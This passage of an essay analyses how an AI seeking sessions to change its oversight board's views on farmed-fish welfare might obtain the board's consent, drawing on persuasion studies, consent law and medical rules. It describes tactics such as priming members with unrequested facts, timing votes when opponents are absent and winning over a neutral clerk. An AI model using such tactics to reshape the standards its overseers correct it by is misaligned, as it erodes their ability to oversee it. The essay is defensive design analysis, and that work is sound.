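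Someone reviewing the board's vote, like the people who only imagined the request, will probably think the members could easily have refused, and she should distrust that impression. The result is also a problem for anyone who hopes that a yes to a plain request will be informative. Suppose a member agreed to 92% of the requests that did not deserve a hearing. Even if she agreed to every request that did, the likelihood ratio would be only 100/92, or about 1.09. A reviewer who gave the case a 50% chance of deserving a hearing would move to about 52% on learning of the member's yes. A majority vote by a board of such members would be even less informative, because the majority would approve practically every request.

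The board would probably do better than that. Strangers in the experiments had to refuse someone to their face. Board members can vote on paper, and refusing things is part of their job. Turning down an AI may also be less awkward than turning down a research assistant, although these experiments didn't test that.

The request could remind people that they can refuse, but psychologists know this reminder as a technique for getting people to agree. For example, someone asking for bus fare adds "but you are free to accept or refuse" and supposedly gets more money. *The Effectiveness of the "But-you-are-free" technique* (Fillon, Souchet and colleagues, 2023) combined 52 experiments with 19,528 participants and found an effect of 0.44 standard deviations, quite large for a few words. But only seven of the studies had a low risk of bias, and their average effect was 0.11, with a 95% interval from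 −0.18 to 0.40. Fillon and colleagues judged the rest of the literature very unlikely to replicate.

The good studies therefore leave open whether the phrase raises compliance noticeably, does nothing or slightly lowers it. A designer shouldn't drop the reminder on this evidence, because the members need to know that they can refuse, but she shouldn't count it as a safeguard. Telling them what happens if they refuse would be more useful, and it would give a persuader less room to sound gracious.

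### What a limit on length might do

The strongest evidence that a developer is guarding against a real risk comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, who ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026 with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. They did not know whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change after a chat with an AI about a non-political topic.

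They tried to find good human persuaders. The table gives each group's average effect, in points on the 100-point scale, and the AI's lead over that group.

| Human persuaders | Who they were | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 of the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 fundraisers, typically with about 10,000 conversations behind them | 6.9 | 5.9 |
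| Elite debaters | 56 debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 of the same debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked at what it would have written in their place. The coaching helped only a little, if at all. The AI's 4.1-point lead over the coached debaters comes from a comparison within the second experiment, and on the same basis it had led the uncoached debaters by 6.0 points. No individual in the first two experiments did better than the AI's average. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

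A fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues also held the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and spent a minute and a half on each, while the AI had written 294 words almost instantly. Under these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6), and the number of checkable factual claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, those who made more claims were more persuasive. The total number of claims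 predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were hardly any more likely to suspect a persuader of making things up when more of its claims were false.

This suggests that a developer should keep the AI's request short, limit the number of claims in it, and not let the AI hold a conversation about it, since the AI could use the conversation to keep adding claims.

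Hackenburg and colleagues measured attitudes and small donations, and nobody in their experiment had to decide whether to let a persuader continue. A limit that reduces how much people change their opinions about policy might not affect how often they agree to listen, especially if most of them agree to almost anything. The researchers also restricted length and speed together, so the result doesn't show how much either restriction would achieve alone. That matters for a written form that members read at home, because speed is irrelevant there.

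Even the limited AI was about as persuasive as coached champion debaters, moving people by nearly ten points. Cutting its claims by two-thirds reduced its effect by only about 30%. The researchers had given it a general strategy of supplying information and a target length. An AI that could draft a thousand versions of a 50-word message and pick the one most likely to persuade these twelve members might do considerably better.

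The finding applies more directly to the ten sessions than to the request for them, because the sessions would be conversations meant to change people's views. The board could agree to the sessions on the condition that the AI writes no more, and no faster, than a person would. The board would then face something like a champion debater, a formidable but familiar kind of persuader.

### Two versions of the board's request

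Here are two requests the board might receive. The AI wrote the open-ended one freely. For the other, the developer wrote a form of about 160 words and the AI filled in the details. All the figures are invented.

| Line | Open-ended request | Fixed form |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | I would like to talk with you about the suffering of farmed fish, which I think all of us have badly underrated. | Subject: how much weight the board gives to the welfare of farmed fish. |
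| 2 | Fish die on farms in enormous numbers, and the evidence that they feel pain has become very hard to dismiss. | Reason for asking: the board marked 31 of the AI's 40 answers on fish farming this year as mistakes. The AI disagrees with 24 of those marks. |
| 3 | I suggest that we start with ten sessions and see where they take us. | Request: ten written sessions of one hour each. The AI will not raise the subject with members at any other time. |
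| 4 | I am not asking you to agree with me, only to look at the question with fresh eyes. | Aim: to persuade members to give farmed fish more weight when they mark answers. |
| 5 | Some of your views may shift, as they do in any good conversation. | Likely effect: in trials, 13 of 20 people moved towards the AI's view. When it argued the opposite view to 20 others, 11 moved towards that. |
| 6 | Your feedback on my answers will be better informed as a result. | Effect on oversight: members who change their minds may stop marking some answers that they would mark as mistakes today. |
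| 7 | You are of course free to say no, though I know how much this board cares about getting things right. | If the board says no: nothing else changes, and the AI may not ask about this subject again for a year. |
| 8 | I am happy to answer questions now, and it would be wonderful to settle this today. | Reply: each member ticks yes or no. A blank form counts as no. |

Line 1 of the open-ended request presupposes its conclusion, since the board has underrated the suffering of fish only if the AI is right. The form avoids this, though the choice of noun is awkward. "Suffering" implies that fish suffer, and "fish farming" would hide that the disagreement is moral. "Welfare" is probably the least bad option.

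The argument about fish begins in line 2 of the open-ended version. The form gives a neutral reason for a hearing, which is that the AI and the board keep disagreeing and the disagreement affects training. From this, a member might conclude either that the board has been unfair or that the AI is stubborn. Anyone can check the numbers against the record.

"See where they take us" in line 3 sets no limit. The form specifies the number and the medium, and rules out private messages in between.

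Line 4 of the open-ended request is misleading. The AI does want the members to agree, and it has just told them that they are wrong. The form states the aim so bluntly that it may put some members off. This biases the vote towards refusal, but members who vote yes after reading the form at least know what they have agreed to.

The comparison to "any good conversation" in line 5 makes the sessions sound harmless. Members learn from the form that the AI moved most people in its trials, whichever side it took. A board that reads this might refuse every request, including the good ones. The developer would then have to make the sessions safer, perhaps by limiting the length of messages, and run the trials again, because leaving the figures out would only hide the problem.

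Line 6 of the open-ended version promises that the members' feedback will be better informed, which assumes that the AI is right about fish. The form describes a change that would happen whether or not the AI is right.

Line 7 of the open-ended request contains the reminder that Fillon and colleagues studied, followed by a compliment that makes refusal look careless. The form tells the members what happens if they refuse. The one-year wait also stops the AI from asking every month until they agree, which would be Flybe's offence on a smaller scale.

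The open-ended request ends by asking for an answer the same day, which is one of the things the Supreme Court disliked about the lawyer's visits. The offer to answer questions is more of a problem because it sounds reasonable. If the members accept it, they will be in a conversation with the AI before they have decided whether to have one. Since they will have questions, the AI could answer those about the arrangements, but not those about fish, briefly in writing, with a copy to every member.

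A word limit would achieve much less without a fixed form, because the AI could still be very persuasive in 160 words of its own. With the form, it chooses only a subject, a few numbers and an aim, and the developer can check each entry before any member sees it. The developer could also use the same form for every request, so that members learn what an ordinary one looks like.

### A fair summary already argues the case

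A conscientious member might complain that the form doesn't give her enough information to judge whether the AI's case deserves ten sessions. She knows that the AI disagrees with 24 of the board's marks, but an AI with a foolish view of fish would disagree just as often.

Whether it does depends on how likely the AI is to be right, how much is at stake if it is, and how likely the sessions are to mislead the board if it is wrong. The form helps her judge the stakes by showing that the dispute affects many of the marks used in training, and the trial figures give some idea of the risk of misleading the board. But the form doesn't help her judge how likely the AI is to be right, and any information that did would also be a reason to agree with the AI.

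Suppose the developer adds one accurate sentence to the request, saying that since the board last discussed the subject, researchers have published new evidence that fish avoid places where they have been hurt. This is a good reason to hold the sessions. It is also part of the argument that fish feel pain, so a member who reads it has begun to hear the case before voting on whether to hear it. Better wording can't separate the reason for the sessions from the argument itself, because the chance that a case is right is usually part of why it deserves a hearing.

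One response is to leave such sentences out and accept that a reviewer could not use the vote as evidence that the AI had a good point. The members would then be deciding whether they want to spend ten hours on a dispute of this size with an AI this persuasive. They are entitled to decide that, and their vote could still carry authority.

The alternative is to allow a very short summary with strict limits on its content. Two checked sentences leave little room for the AI's skill to decide the vote. If someone who disagrees with the AI about fish accepts the sentences as a fair statement of its case, most of their persuasive force presumably comes from the case itself. A developer who does this should limit the number of claims as well as the number of words, because Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of claims was more closely associated with persuasion. Someone other than the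 AI should check every claim before the members read it. In the experiments, false claims were about as persuasive as true ones, so the members can't be expected to catch the false ones.

This seems the better choice for the board, provided the summary is short. A board that knows nothing about the merits will tend to grant every request or refuse them all, which makes the form of little use.

Ohio's rule for lawyers suggests another way to separate information from the request. A lawyer could tell an accident victim about her legal rights without being asked, but he could not accept her as a client as a result. The Supreme Court described that as using the information "as bait". Similarly, the AI could report new research on fish whenever its ordinary work called for it, and the form could leave the subject out. But this might just move the persuasion earlier. An AI that planned to ask for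 sessions in June could spend the spring slipping well-chosen facts about fish into its answers, and by June the members would find even the plainest form convincing.

The developer can't prevent this entirely without stopping the AI from answering questions about fish. But the developer could attach to the form a list of everything the AI had told the members about fish in the previous six months, marking which items they had asked for. Many unrequested facts would be a good reason to postpone the vote.

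## Who should ask for the permission

Even with a fixed form, somebody has to bring it to the members, take their questions and collect the votes. If the AI does all this, it regains some of the influence that the form took away. It could hold the vote on an afternoon when two opponents are absent, or answer a question about the timetable so charmingly that a doubtful member agrees. The developer could instead give the job to a third party, who can do two quite different things.

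### Obtaining consent and giving it

Suppose the developer hires a clerk, who hands out the form and counts the votes. The clerk obtains the board's consent, but the members give it. Now suppose the clerk reads the form, decides the sessions are a good idea and signs on the board's behalf. That is proxy consent, the kind a parent gives for a child's operation. An AI's defenders could describe either arrangement as "independent consent", so a reviewer should check who made the decision.

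If the clerk only obtains the members' consent, the members still waive their own claims and decide whether the sessions happen, and their votes are still evidence of what they think. The clerk contributes no judgement of her own and only removes one way the AI's skill could influence the vote.

A proxy's signature counts for much less in the board's case. Doctors turn to proxies mainly when a patient can't decide for himself, but the board can decide for itself. The proxy can't waive a member's claim to be left in peace unless that member has given her the power to waive it. Her yes might be good evidence that the case deserves a hearing, especially if she has a month to study it, but it shows only her opinion. Using a proxy also makes the AI's task easier, since it has to persuade one person instead of seven.

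The members' terms of office may not let them authorise arguments about the standards they use to correct the AI. In that case, the developer could give that permission itself. The AI could then approach the board as an institution, and each member could still decline to take part. The sessions probably need permission from both the developer and the board. If the board refuses, the developer shouldn't substitute its own permission, because members who voted no would then face ten sessions that someone else had accepted for them.

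### Medical rules that bring in an outsider

Medical researchers have had a rule for decades about who should ask for consent. The Declaration of Helsinki (World Medical Association, 1964, last revised in 2024), an ethical code for research on human beings, requires a doctor to be especially careful when she wants to enrol someone who depends on her. A suitably qualified person who is independent of the relationship must then seek the consent. A patient whose own cancer doctor invites him into her trial may worry that she'll lose interest in him if he refuses, and he can refuse a stranger more easily.

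The Helsinki rule protects the patient from one kind of pressure. The stranger has to be independent of the relationship, but he could still be a very persuasive colleague who badly wants the trial to succeed. The board's position also differs from the patient's, because the AI formally answers to the board. Members might still depend on the AI for routine work, such as summarising their papers and drafting their minutes, and might not want to sour a useful working relationship. But the developer mainly worries about the AI's skill, and the Helsinki rule would help with that only if the stranger were less skilled or less keen.

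The declaration also makes doctors and other researchers responsible for protecting research participants, and never the participants themselves, "even though they have given consent". A developer could adopt the same principle. If the sessions went badly, it could not excuse itself by saying that the members had agreed to them or that an independent clerk had asked for their permission.

American rules on living organ donors give the outsider a different job. The eCFR's *§ 482.98 Condition of participation*, a section of the federal regulations for hospitals, requires a programme that transplants organs from living donors to identify an independent advocate, or a team of them, for the donor. Suppose a man is thinking of giving his sister a kidney. The surgeons would like to operate, and his family may be pressing him. The advocate represents and advises him, and makes sure that his decision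 is informed and free from coercion. She has to understand informed consent and how families put pressure on donors, and she can't routinely take part in transplant work.

Under the regulation, the advocate is closer to an adviser than to a proxy or a requester. She is on the donor's side while somebody else asks, and she has to respect what the donor decides. The rule has an obvious weakness, because the transplant programme chooses the advocate. The section doesn't specify who pays her or who can dismiss her. An advocate whose contract comes up for renewal every year might hesitate to send a third willing donor home.

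### When the surgeon had to ask in person

For four years, Pennsylvania had nearly the opposite rule. In 2007 Megan Shinal consulted a neurosurgeon, Steven Toms, about a non-malignant brain tumour that had grown back and threatened her eyesight. *Delegation of Physician Responsibility in Obtaining Informed Consent* (2018) recounts Toms's testimony that they discussed two approaches. He could remove the whole tumour, which offered the best chance of long-term survival, or only part of it, which was safer in the short term but would probably let it grow back. The consultation lasted 20 minutes. Shinal later asked his physician assistant some questions. At a clinic visit, the assistant also gave her information about the surgery, and Shinal signed the consent form.

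During the operation, Toms perforated Shinal's carotid artery, which caused a stroke, brain injury and partial blindness. Shinal sued and testified that she would have chosen the safer approach if she had known about it. The trial judge told the jury that it could consider anything she had learned from Toms's qualified assistants, and the jury found for Toms.

In June 2017, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court ordered a new trial, holding that informed consent "requires direct communication between physician and patient" (quoted in Kramer and Tran, 2017, *Seismic Shift in Pennsylvania Medical Malpractice Informed Consent Cases*). The court reasoned that a surgeon who hasn't talked with the patient can't be confident that the patient understands the risks and alternatives.

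The vote was four to three. Robeznieks's *Informed-consent ruling may have “far-reaching, negative impact”* reports that Justice Max Baer, dissenting, pointed out that the state's law gave doctors the duty to obtain consent but didn't require them to convey all the information themselves. The American Medical Association's lawyers had argued that the law concerned what a patient has been told, not who told her. Pennsylvania's legislature later took a similar view. Stevens & Lee's *Back to 2017* reports that the governor signed a law in June 2021 that again let doctors delegate the task. According to Post & Schell's *Pennsylvania Amends MCARE Informed Consent Provisions*, if the patient asks for an answer from the doctor who will perform the procedure, that doctor has to obtain the consent.

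The 2017 rule needn't be circular, because Toms could not have used surgery to get Shinal's signature. It looks circular because it required the person who wanted to use a power over the patient to ask for the permission.

Shinal could also still object after the operation. She decided that nobody had properly told her about the alternatives, and she sued her surgeon. If the AI's sessions succeed, the members will probably have lost the opinions that would have led them to complain.

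### A surgeon who is also a gifted talker

Suppose another surgeon is as good at talking as she is at operating, and a patient who would have refused anyone else agrees to let her take out his gallbladder because of her charm. That charm gives her no further power over him once he is under anaesthetic, so the permission isn't circular.

Now suppose the patient refuses because anaesthetics terrify him, and the surgeon proposes six conversations to talk him out of his fear. He agrees to them because she is so persuasive. She is no more charming than before, but this permission is circular because her persuasiveness led him to authorise more persuasion. So it doesn't matter whether the requester is a surgeon or an AI. A reviewer has to compare how the permission was obtained with what it allows.

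A patient might also say yes because the surgeon has the best results in the country. Her skill then helped to get permission for its own use, but as a fact that the patient could check and weigh, and she didn't have to use it on him to get his agreement. Similarly, a board member could vote for the sessions because the AI has raised important points on other subjects, as long as the board member learned this from the record and not from a new demonstration.

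The distinction explains why a rule like Pennsylvania's is safe for surgery but not for persuasion, though the court's reasons for it still partly apply to the board case. The AI knows its own argument best, and a clerk may not be able to answer the members' questions. The developer shouldn't copy the 2021 compromise, under which one question to the surgeon makes the surgeon the requester, because an AI could then become the requester just by using a form that left members curious. It would be better for the clerk to carry written questions and answers between the members and the AI.

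### What changes when somebody else writes the question

The largest body of field evidence on how people answer requests for consent comes from advertising. Under EU law, a website normally needs a visitor's consent before it stores advertising cookies on her device. These small files let companies recognise her across sites. The website wants her to agree, and it also designs the banner that asks her.

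Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, varied the consent banner on one German website in three experiments with more than 80,000 visitors. More visitors accepted tracking when they could only say yes or no than when they had to decide category by category, and visual nudges towards acceptance had a large effect. Utz and colleagues concluded that fewer than 0.1% of visitors would actively consent to third-party cookies if websites pre-selected nothing and asked about each purpose separately. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) found, in a much smaller field experiment with 40 people, that moving the refusal button off the banner's first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points.

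Apple has taken part of the design of consent requests away from the developers who want consent. Since April 2021, an iPhone app that wants to track its user across other companies' apps and websites has had to show a standard prompt. The developer chooses when the prompt appears and can add a line of explanation, but Apple wrote the question and the two answers. In the first weeks, the analytics company Flurry reported that about 4% of American users and 12% of users worldwide were allowing tracking, based on daily samples of roughly 2.5 million and 5.3 million people. Other companies counted differently, for example by including only people who had seen a prompt, and reported rates several times higher.

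Comparing these low rates with the high acceptance rates of some cookie banners can't show that the independent requester made the difference. The word "tracking" appears in Apple's prompt, while the text of many banners is about cookies and improving the visitor's experience. Refusing Apple's prompt takes one tap, but refusing a banner may take several. The iPhone owners were deciding in 2021 about apps they had chosen to install, while the banner was shown to visitors of a German website in 2019. Any of these differences could account for much of the gap. The rates also depend heavily on who is counted, as the disagreement among the companies that measured Apple's prompt shows.

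In the banner experiments, the same website asked every time, but the answers still varied enormously with the banner's design. This suggests that an outside requester helps mainly by keeping the persuader from designing the request. If the board's clerk hands out a form that the AI wrote, most of the benefit is probably lost.

The EU has considered going further than Apple by moving the whole decision into the browser. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that websites be required to obey an automatic signal from the visitor's browser that accepts or refuses cookies. Visitors would set their preferences once, and websites would no longer design the question. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that large browser makers would have had four years to offer such signals.

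The member states' governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, dropped the idea in June 2026. In September, 19 groups, including consumer and digital rights organisations, published a letter asking for its return. Rijo (2026), in *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix Google lobbied out*, reports that they called it the only simplification in the package that would benefit ordinary people. The Council left it out again when it settled its position on 21 October. The signal could still come back, because the Council has to negotiate with the European Parliament once Parliament adopts its own position, which Cornelißen expects in February 2027.

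Under the Council's text, the website would still ask for permission, but under tighter limits. Visitors could refuse with one click, and the website could not ask again for the same purpose for four months. The Commission had wanted six months, according to Cornelißen. The fixed form's tick box and one-year wait work in much the same way, and neither set of limits does much about a requester who is persuasive the first time.

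### A chatbot as the requester

In medicine, some ethicists want an AI to ask for the patient's consent. In *Consent-GPT*, Allen, Earp and colleagues (2023) imagine a woman who has decided in principle to have her fallopian tubes tied. She gets an app that answers her questions for several weeks before the operation, instead of a hurried talk with a junior doctor. Her doctor receives a transcript, confirms the details with her on the day and remains responsible for making sure her consent is valid.

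Allen and colleagues base much of their case on how badly people obtain consent now. They cite a survey of 281 trainees in obstetrics and gynaecology, nearly 90% of whom had obtained consent for a procedure without knowing enough about its risks. In a study of Irish surgical interns, 73% had never been supervised while taking consent. Allen and colleagues conclude that a chatbot would probably do better than a junior doctor under the same conditions, and that if the evidence confirms this, doctors might have a duty to use one. They acknowledge that a chatbot can invent facts. It also can't recognise the limits of its own competence, as a junior doctor should, or take responsibility for mistakes.

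Critics objected to the paper's treatment of trust, and a follow-up study surveyed the public about part of that issue. In *Is Consent-GPT valid?*, Allen, Hannikainen and colleagues (2025) showed 376 people in the UK the same written conversation about a gallbladder operation. They told one group that the patient had talked to the surgeon, another that it was a junior doctor, and the rest that it was a chatbot. The table shows the share of each group who agreed, strongly or somewhat, that the patient's consent was valid.

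| Who asked | Readers | Agreed the consent was valid | Agreed strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 124 | 98% | 86% |
| Junior doctor | 131 | 96% | 89% |
| Chatbot | 121 | 88% | 63% |

The wording of the conversation didn't vary, so this is a cleaner test of who asks than the comparison between Apple and the banners. But the doctors had ten minutes with the patient on the morning of the operation, while the chatbot was available online for two weeks. These differences should have favoured the chatbot, so its lower rating probably reflects what people think of chatbots. About 36% of readers also disagreed that they would be satisfied with the chatbot's process if they were the patient. The experiment didn't test whether patients would say yes more or less often to a chatbot, because the readers judged a consent the patient had already given.

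The readers barely distinguished between the surgeon and the junior doctor. They evidently didn't share the Pennsylvania court's view that the person who operates has to do the explaining, and they didn't seem to give extra credit to a requester who wouldn't be operating. So a board that brings in an outside clerk shouldn't expect this to impress the public much, and should do it because of what the clerk prevents.

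Consent-GPT isn't circular either, because, as in Shinal's case, the permission is for surgery, which the app doesn't perform. A company could sell the board something similar, a second AI that presents the form and answers questions. But if it were a copy of the first AI, it would have the same skill and presumably the same opinion about fish, so the developer would have changed only the name on the request. Even an unrelated AI could be a very strong persuader, and then the members' permission would result from the same kind of power they were authorising. An AI that could only read out the form and repeat approved answers would be less worrying, but a person could do that too, and the developer could hold a person to account.

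### How a third party fails

The party asking for permission can have its own interests. Apple sells advertising, and its tracking prompt made business harder for other companies that sell it. In March 2025 the French competition authority fined Apple €150 million for how it applied the prompt between April 2021 and July 2023. The authority objected that users could refuse an outside company's tracking in one step but had to consent twice, and that Apple at first didn't ask for consent in its own apps. It did not object to the aim of protecting users.

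Many users were presumably glad to have the prompt anyway. A third party's interests don't always favour a yes, and Apple's seem to have favoured a no. This would be a problem for the board too, because if the clerk came from a fish-farming company, she might present the request so coldly that the members turned down a case they ought to have heard. Browser makers may also have mixed interests. Google, which makes a browser but earns most of its money from advertising, lobbied against the browser signal, as Dachwitz reports in *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* (2026).

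A requester with no stake can still depend on the persuader for information. The trainees in the Consent-GPT paper had no obvious reason to mislead patients, but most had at some point asked for consent to a procedure they didn't know enough about. The board's clerk may know nothing about fish. If a member asks her whether the evidence is really new, she'll be inclined to check with the AI, and the member will get the AI's answer from someone neutral. This could be worse than hearing it from the AI directly, because the member has no reason to be on guard.

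Reducing what the clerk needs to know is easier than teaching her about fish, which might not solve this because the AI may be the best teacher available. Somebody else checks the form beforehand, and she answers only questions about procedure. This is slightly less convenient for the board, and members who want to discuss the merits need to find someone else.

The persuader might also win the requester over before she asks for permission. If the clerk spends several weeks preparing requests with the AI, it has time to convince her that the fish case is important. She would then bring the form to the board with enthusiasm. Nobody would have lied, and the clerk would sincerely describe herself as independent.

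An example with invented figures shows how much damage this could do. Suppose that when a neutral clerk asks, the board approves 80% of the requests that deserve a hearing and 20% of those that don't, a likelihood ratio of 4. When the AI has won the clerk over, the board approves 95% of the deserving requests and 90% of the others. If the AI wins the clerk over half the time, regardless of the merits, the board approves 87.5% of deserving requests and 55% of undeserving ones, and the likelihood ratio falls to about 1.6. A reviewer who started out 50% confident that a case deserved a hearing would be 80% confident after an approval if she knew the clerk was neutral, but only about 61% confident if she couldn't tell whether the AI had won the clerk over.

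The vote would also have less authority, because the members would still be responding to the AI's skill, which reached them through the clerk. Aytac's revised principle covers power exercised indirectly, so adding an intermediary would not by itself make the permission valid.

### A checklist for the board

The developer should probably look for an unremarkable person to make the request. A distinguished ethicist's prestige would give members a reason to say yes, and she would be tempted to give her opinion. A clerk from an outside body who reads out a form and counts the votes would be a less useful target for the AI. The checklist below applies to whoever makes the request, and a reviewer can also use it to check a permission the board has already given.

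| Question | Good answer | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the requester? | An outside body chose her for a fixed term, before the AI had a request to make. | The AI suggested her, or the developer picked her for this request. |
| Who pays her? | The outside body pays the same fee whether the board says yes or no. | Her bonus or her next contract depends on requests going through. |
| Who briefs her? | A person who has checked the form against the records briefs her in writing. | She learned about the subject from the AI. |
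| Who can remove her? | Only the outside body can, and only for misconduct. | The developer can replace her after a result it dislikes. |
| What contact has she had with the AI? | She has never discussed the subject with it, and a log covers everything else. | They prepared the request together. |
| What may she tell the members? | She reads out the form, explains how to vote and collects written questions. | She tells them what she thinks of the case. |
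| Does she have a stake in the subject? | She has no ties to fish farming or to campaigns against it. | Her employer would gain or lose from a change in the board's views. |

The developer usually funds the outside body, and somebody has to choose it, so even the good options are only partly independent. A small developer might have to settle for picking the requester at random from staff who don't work on the AI. That would fall short of the conditions on pay and removal, since the requester would still work for the developer. It could still meet the conditions on briefing and contact, which probably matter most because they keep the AI's arguments from reaching the members through the requester.

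The opening talk meets almost none of these criteria, because the AI appointed itself, needed no briefing and told the members what it thought. Removing it as the requester would also have been difficult, because no rule required anyone else to ask.

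## Giving the overseers an adviser and an opponent

A neutral clerk who reads out a form doesn't help the members decide how to vote. They know what the AI has requested, but only the AI has thought hard about the sessions. The developer could give the board an adviser who works only for the members, or an opponent who argues against the request as skilfully as the AI could argue for it. Lawyers know a good deal about advisers because English judges have spent more than two centuries deciding cases about people who gave their property to someone with influence over them.

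### The presumption of undue influence

Under the doctrine of undue influence, a court can undo a gift or a contract. Sometimes a person can prove that the other party actually pressured her, for example with threats. But influence often works in private and leaves little evidence, so courts will also presume it in some circumstances. The leading modern account is in the House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), a decision of what was then Britain's highest court. For a gift, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

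1. The person challenging the gift shows that she trusted the recipient with her affairs, or that he had some other ascendancy over her. For certain relationships, such as doctor and patient, the court assumes this and won't hear evidence against it.
2. She shows that the gift calls for an explanation, because friendship, charity and other ordinary motives wouldn't account for it. Without this step, a child's birthday present to a parent would look suspicious.
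3. The recipient then has to produce evidence that she decided freely. Usually he tries to show that she had independent advice.
4. If he fails, the court infers undue influence and can set the gift aside.

*Allcard v Skinner* (Allen, 2022) recounts the classic 1887 case. A vicar introduced Miss Allcard, aged 26, to an Anglican sisterhood that worked among the London poor. She joined, took a vow of poverty and promised obedience to the superior, Miss Skinner. Over the next few years she gave the sisterhood most of what she had inherited from her father. She left in 1879 and six years later sued for the return of gifts worth £10,171.

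The appeal judges found that Miss Skinner had put no pressure on Miss Allcard beyond the vows and rules themselves, and that the money had gone to the sisterhood's legitimate purposes. But Miss Allcard had promised not to seek outside advice without Miss Skinner's consent, and Ridge (2003), in *The Equitable Doctrine of Undue Influence*, explains that this made it impossible to rebut the presumption of undue influence. Miss Allcard lost only because she had waited too long to sue.

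The trial judge had disagreed. He thought it enough that she had joined with "intelligent intention" after talking to her brother, a barrister. The appeal judges looked at her position when she made the gifts, by which time she was living under the rule of obedience. By the same reasoning, advice that the board's members received when they took up their posts wouldn't count for much after the AI had worked with them for a year.

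The board could meet the first condition for a presumption if its members rely on the AI's judgement or can't match its reasoning. The second depends on what people would expect such a board to do. Letting the AI explain one disputed answer needs no explanation, but giving it ten hours to change the standards the board uses to correct it probably does.

The AI's defenders would then have to show that the members decided freely, and a critic of the vote would no longer have to prove that the board would have refused without the talk. But a presumption only settles who loses when the evidence is missing, so a reviewer who voids the vote on this ground hasn't established that the AI's skill decided it.

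Some members might find the presumption insulting, since they are competent adults and said yes. Lord Justice Bowen, one of the appeal judges, answered this kind of objection by saying that Miss Allcard was free to give her property to anyone she liked, and that the court was restricting what Miss Skinner could in good conscience keep. Similarly, a developer that discounts the board's vote is limiting what the AI may do with that vote, and the members can vote again after taking advice.

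The remedy works less well here. A court can order a sisterhood to return railway stock, and a developer can cancel sessions that haven't started, but cancelling the vote after the tenth session won't restore the members' earlier opinions.

### Understanding the request is not enough

In 1999 Dennis Pritler, a retired teacher in poor health, told a neighbour to cash in his investments and keep the money. She had been shopping for him and bringing him meals. The investments came to £297,005, nearly 92% of his liquid assets, and selling them created a tax bill of almost £50,000. He died a few weeks later and a cousin sued. The trial judge found that the gift was Pritler's own idea, that he had been thinking about it for nearly a year, and that the neighbour had put no pressure on him.

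In *Hammond v Osborn & Anor* (2002), the Court of Appeal set the gift aside anyway because Pritler had received no advice from anyone. One of the judges quoted a textbook's remark that the problem in such cases is "not lack of understanding but lack of independence". Pritler lacked both, since nobody had told him how much he was giving away, so his case doesn't cleanly separate the two. A few months earlier, the House of Lords had made the general point that someone may fully understand what a large gift involves and still make it under another person's influence, and that whether outside advice freed the giver from that influence is a question of fact in each case.

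A board member could likewise pass an exam on the AI's form and still vote yes because the AI has made refusal feel foolish. The form deals only with ignorance. An adviser can do slightly more by giving the member a chance to say aloud, with the AI absent, that she doesn't really want the sessions.

The neighbour's lawyer argued that she had behaved blamelessly and that this should rebut the presumption. The Court of Appeal disagreed. It said that courts set such gifts aside on grounds of public policy, even if the recipient did nothing wrong, and that the evidence must show positively that nobody abused the giver's trust. On this view, an AI that was honest throughout its opening talk would still need to show that the members had made up their own minds.

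### The bank, the wife and the solicitor

The 2001 decision covered eight cases in which wives had offered their share of the family home as security for their husbands' business debts. When the businesses failed to pay, the wives said they had signed under their husbands' influence. The banks hadn't influenced anybody, but they stood to benefit from the signatures. A developer is in much the same position when it relies on a permission its AI obtained, so the procedure the House of Lords laid down for banks is a useful model.

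A bank has to act whenever a wife offers to guarantee her husband's debts, even if nothing looks wrong. The same applies to husbands and to unmarried couples. The bank doesn't have to investigate the marriage, which would be intrusive and usually inconclusive. It must either explain the risks to the wife itself at a private meeting or write to her directly and ask her to choose a solicitor. If it writes, it must tell her that it wants a solicitor involved so that she can't dispute the guarantee later. It then sends the solicitor the financial details and any reason it has to suspect that her husband has misled her, and waits for the solicitor to confirm in writing that he has advised her.

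The solicitor meets her face to face, without her husband. The table lists the minimum he must cover and a rough equivalent for an adviser to the board.

| The wife's solicitor | The board's adviser |
|---|---|
| Explains the documents and what could happen if she signs, including losing her home or going bankrupt. | Explains what the sessions would involve, and that members may stop correcting answers they would correct today. |
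| Explains how serious the risks are, including the size of the debt, whether the bank could increase it without asking her, and what else could repay it. | Goes through the AI's trial results, whether the sessions could grow, and who else would catch a mistake that the board stopped catching. |
| Tells her that the decision is hers alone. | Tells members that they can refuse without giving reasons. |
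| Asks whether she wants to go ahead, or wants him to negotiate better terms. | Asks whether members want to go ahead, or would prefer fewer sessions or a written report. |

The adviser helps the members decide whether to listen to the AI, and can do that well without having an opinion about fish or knowing whether the AI is right.

The board's adviser doesn't need to approve of its decision either. The House of Lords said that a wife may enter a financially unwise arrangement for her own reasons. Her solicitor should tell her that he thinks it unwise, but he should refuse to act only if someone is obviously and grievously wronging her. The developer should not give the adviser a veto, which would turn her into something like a proxy.

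The low threshold is also worth copying. If every request to change the board's views brings in an adviser, her presence doesn't imply that the AI has done anything wrong, and the developer never has to guess when influence is likely.

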